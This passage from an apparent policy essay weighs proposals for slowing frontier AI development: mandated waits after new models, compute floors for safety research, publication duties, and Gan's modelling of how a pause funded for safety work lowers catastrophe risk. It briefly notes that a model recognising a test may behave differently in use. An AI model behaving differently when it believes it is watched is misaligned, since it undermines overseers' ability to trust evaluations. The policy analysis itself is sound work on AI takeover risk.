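A two-week wait is short, but it recurs with every such model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that keeping the rule in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

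The value of such delays depends on what people do with them. Anthropic says that delaying its next pretraining run helped it move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Over the past few months it has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is moving more than 100 others. Readers cannot tell from the number of fixes how serious the issues were, or how many Anthropic would have fixed without the delay. But the transfers suggest that a company can turn capability researchers into safety researchers fairly quickly.

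The rule's weak point is that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer, compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore because nothing in the software enforces them. The criticism is fair, but in October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators with enough access could check which projects used a new model in its first 14 days.

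### Compute floors and the duty to publish

The AI Futures Project has tried to write rules that do not depend on a company's good faith. The simplest of its August 2026 options is a complete pause in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies could not spend compute on any research, including safety research, so inspectors would not have to classify it. The group regards this as a stopgap and would prefer to let some safety work continue if regulators could tell it apart from capability research.

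Another option is to set *compute floors*, minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In the group's example, a company must use at least 70 percent of its compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The company could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to nonprofit researchers.

A company could label almost anything as safety research, because it knows far more about its own projects than a regulator does and much of the work improves both safety and capabilities. For example, training models on human feedback made them better behaved and much more useful, which is why Belrose thought alignment and capability research were almost inseparable.

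The group proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of all work done under the safety floor, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay for the research alone but share the benefit with all its competitors. The requirement would also make the auditor's job easier, because checking whether work has been published is simpler than judging its purpose.

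But publication can make the research less useful. A company will not want to use its best code and algorithms in published experiments, because publication would leak them. Its safety researchers might therefore study systems unlike those it sells. The group suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. With advance approval, companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. If the arrangement produced safety results without much capability progress, regulators would raise the floor to 25 percent.

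Publication has another drawback when only one country slows down. Foreign developers outside its rules can also read the results and benefit from any capability progress the work inadvertently reveals.

### The case against exemptions

Even honest safety research may speed up the development that a pause is supposed to slow. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that the minimum 25 percent of compute reserved for safety will advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent directly on them would. This would effectively double the 5 percent that companies may officially spend on capabilities.

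A company could also abuse the floor for customers by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's model and send it back. The records would show an ordinary sale. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

The same concern applies to the group's proposed nine-month lag on the models used for AI research. Ideally the group would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop these exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to game. It also suggests allowing safety research only on compute within the published allocation, so that nobody could pass off other work as safety research.

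The dispute over MERS experiments on mice showed that the same experiment can be restricted or allowed depending on how a rule is worded. In AI, a company can also profit from doing restricted research, so an exemption for safety work would be weak without outside inspection. Whether a weak exemption would still be better than none depends on how much protection the research provides and how much it advances AI capabilities.

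### What safety work adds to a pause

A pause frees compute and staff for other work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. But if slowing down becomes necessary, they want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

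Gan estimates how much that choice matters. In the scenario from the section on training pauses, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later hazard by the same proportion. A laboratory that devotes the usual 5 percent of its compute to safety research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard each month.

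Extra compute speeds up learning, with diminishing returns. Putting all compute into safety research uses 20 times as much as usual but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. With no compute for safety research, learning continues at half the usual speed because staff still learn something from the models in use.

A one-year pause in which all compute goes to serving customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 63 percent if it begins at the best time. If the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research instead, the probability falls to about 20 percent.

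A pause without safety research can leave a laboratory with no more safety knowledge than if it had never paused. Suppose a twelve-month pause begins at the start, and the laboratory learns at half speed during it, gaining six ordinary months' worth of safety knowledge. Because of the overhang, it then reaches the final model in 11.2 months instead of 18. It arrives with 17.2 months' worth of safety knowledge, slightly less than the 18 it would have had without a pause. If the freed compute goes to safety research, it arrives with about 37 months' worth.

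Gan repeats the comparison for ten versions of the safety technology. They include the main scenario and versions in which research is more or less productive, early findings lose their value, safety work advances capabilities, or the danger continues after the final model arrives. The table shows how much each rule lowers the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. A minus sign means the rule raises it.

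| Rule | Main scenario | Worst of ten versions | Best of ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Year's pause, freed compute goes to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Year's pause, all compute serves customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.7 |
| More safety compute, taken from customers, with no slowdown | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |
| Lag on models used for research | 6.8 | -12.1 | 36.0 |
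| Monthly risk ceiling | 10.5 | -24.5 | 73.7 |

In all ten versions, shifting compute from customers to safety research without slowing development does more good than a year's pause without safety research. The rules that put a lot of compute into safety research early are the most dependable, and the risk ceiling is the least predictable. In August the AI Futures Project thought a ceiling was probably the ideal rule, but by December it preferred limits on the compute used for AI research, as Lifland explains.

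Every rule does worst when safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main scenario. If the research yields no protection, compute floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, as noted in the section on training pauses. The lag raises it by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes near the end. Compute floors still raise the risk at one hundredth of the assumed productivity, but at a quarter they lower it by 15 points. They become worthwhile somewhere between those values, which is not a very demanding condition.

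In one of the ten versions, a fifth of safety compute in effect advances capabilities, the same proportion that the AI Futures Project assumes. With this leak, a pause that allows safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48.7 percentage points instead of 54.8. A pause that forbids safety research to prevent the leak lowers it by only 12.3 points. On these numbers, a leak of that size is a good reason to audit an exemption for safety research, but not to refuse one. This conclusion doesn't apply to a company that secretly uses most of its safety compute to build stronger models, because such a company would hardly be pausing.

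### Learning first and developing later

Gan also describes a policy, called *learn-then-replay*, that uses a pause for safety research as fully as possible. For 12 months the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and does not improve its models. It then develops them on the same schedule it would have followed without the pause, one year late.

The replay needs little compute because the laboratory's supply has quadrupled over the year. At full speed, the laboratory would have used half of its original compute to improve its models. That amount is now one eighth of its supply. The other seven eighths go to safety research, which continues at nearly its maximum speed while development catches up with the old schedule. Since the laboratory does not use its extra chips to speed up development, the policy also avoids the rush that critics of a pause expect from a compute overhang.

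Gan asks when a regulator could promise both to keep the hazard at or below a rate equivalent to a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in a month and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months, so that a rival could not overtake. The answer depends on how productive safety research is compared with the productivity assumed in the main scenario.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, and with all compute devoted to the task, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If research were only 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the halvings would take all 30 months. If it were any less productive,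 no policy could meet both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

Learn-then-replay needs a productivity of at least 0.69, because it has to use some compute for development and each new step adds some danger that is not counted in the lower figure of 0.57. We don't know whether another policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison somewhat understates the policy's benefit, because the 75 percent assumes the higher productivity of the main scenario. If research were half as productive as assumed there and nothing else changed, the full-speed figure would be 93.5 percent. At the main scenario's productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent probability.

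Customers get nothing for 30 months. By Gan's measure, they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service and all of the value of the first two years. A company probably could not survive this unless a government paid its bills. In a shorter version, the laboratory learns for only 7.5 months and then gives 39 percent of its compute to customers. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value and an 8 percent risk remains, but the laboratory keeps both promises only if research is at least as productive as in the main scenario.

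### The number nobody has measured

Gan derived the assumed productivity of safety research, 8.3 percent a month, from an illustrative judgment by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated the regulation as a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research, and calculated how productive that research would have to be to achieve the reduction.

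At that rate, a second year of the same pause would lower the probability to about 18 percent. If research were half as productive, two years would lower it only to about 41 percent. Much of the disagreement about how long to slow down is about how quickly research would reduce the risk. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, even with AI speeding up the research.

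It is hard to measure how much a piece of safety research reduces the risk of an AI takeover because no takeover has happened. Researchers cannot compare cases before and after, as health agencies do with measles and vaccination campaigns. They can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. They would also need to know how well their findings protect models that do not exist yet.

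Gan's main scenario assumes that everything researchers learn from an early model fully protects later ones. Belrose's objection amounts to doubting this and expecting stronger models to teach researchers more. Gan varies both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which safety research continues, after which development follows the old schedule. The last two columns show how many percentage points the probability of catastrophe falls.

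| Productivity of research on the final model, compared with the first | Share of early knowledge that still protects at the end | Best month to begin | Fall if the pause begins at once | Fall if it begins in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

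Waiting for better models helps noticeably only in the last row, and even there an immediate pause gets most of the benefit. Losing half of the early knowledge matters more, cutting the benefit of a pause by about 15 points. It also raises the productivity that learn-then-replay needs from 0.69 to 1.07, so the policy would no longer meet both promises at the assumed productivity. The one-half figure is a guess. If almost none of that knowledge carried over, which is roughly what Amodei believes about the models of 2023, safety research during an early pause would achieve very little.

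Developers could start measuring this before a pause. For example, whenever Anthropic finishes a stronger model, it could use the 14 days to test the safety methods it developed on the previous one and publish how many still work. Repeating this a few times would give regulators some idea of whether half is too pessimistic or too optimistic.
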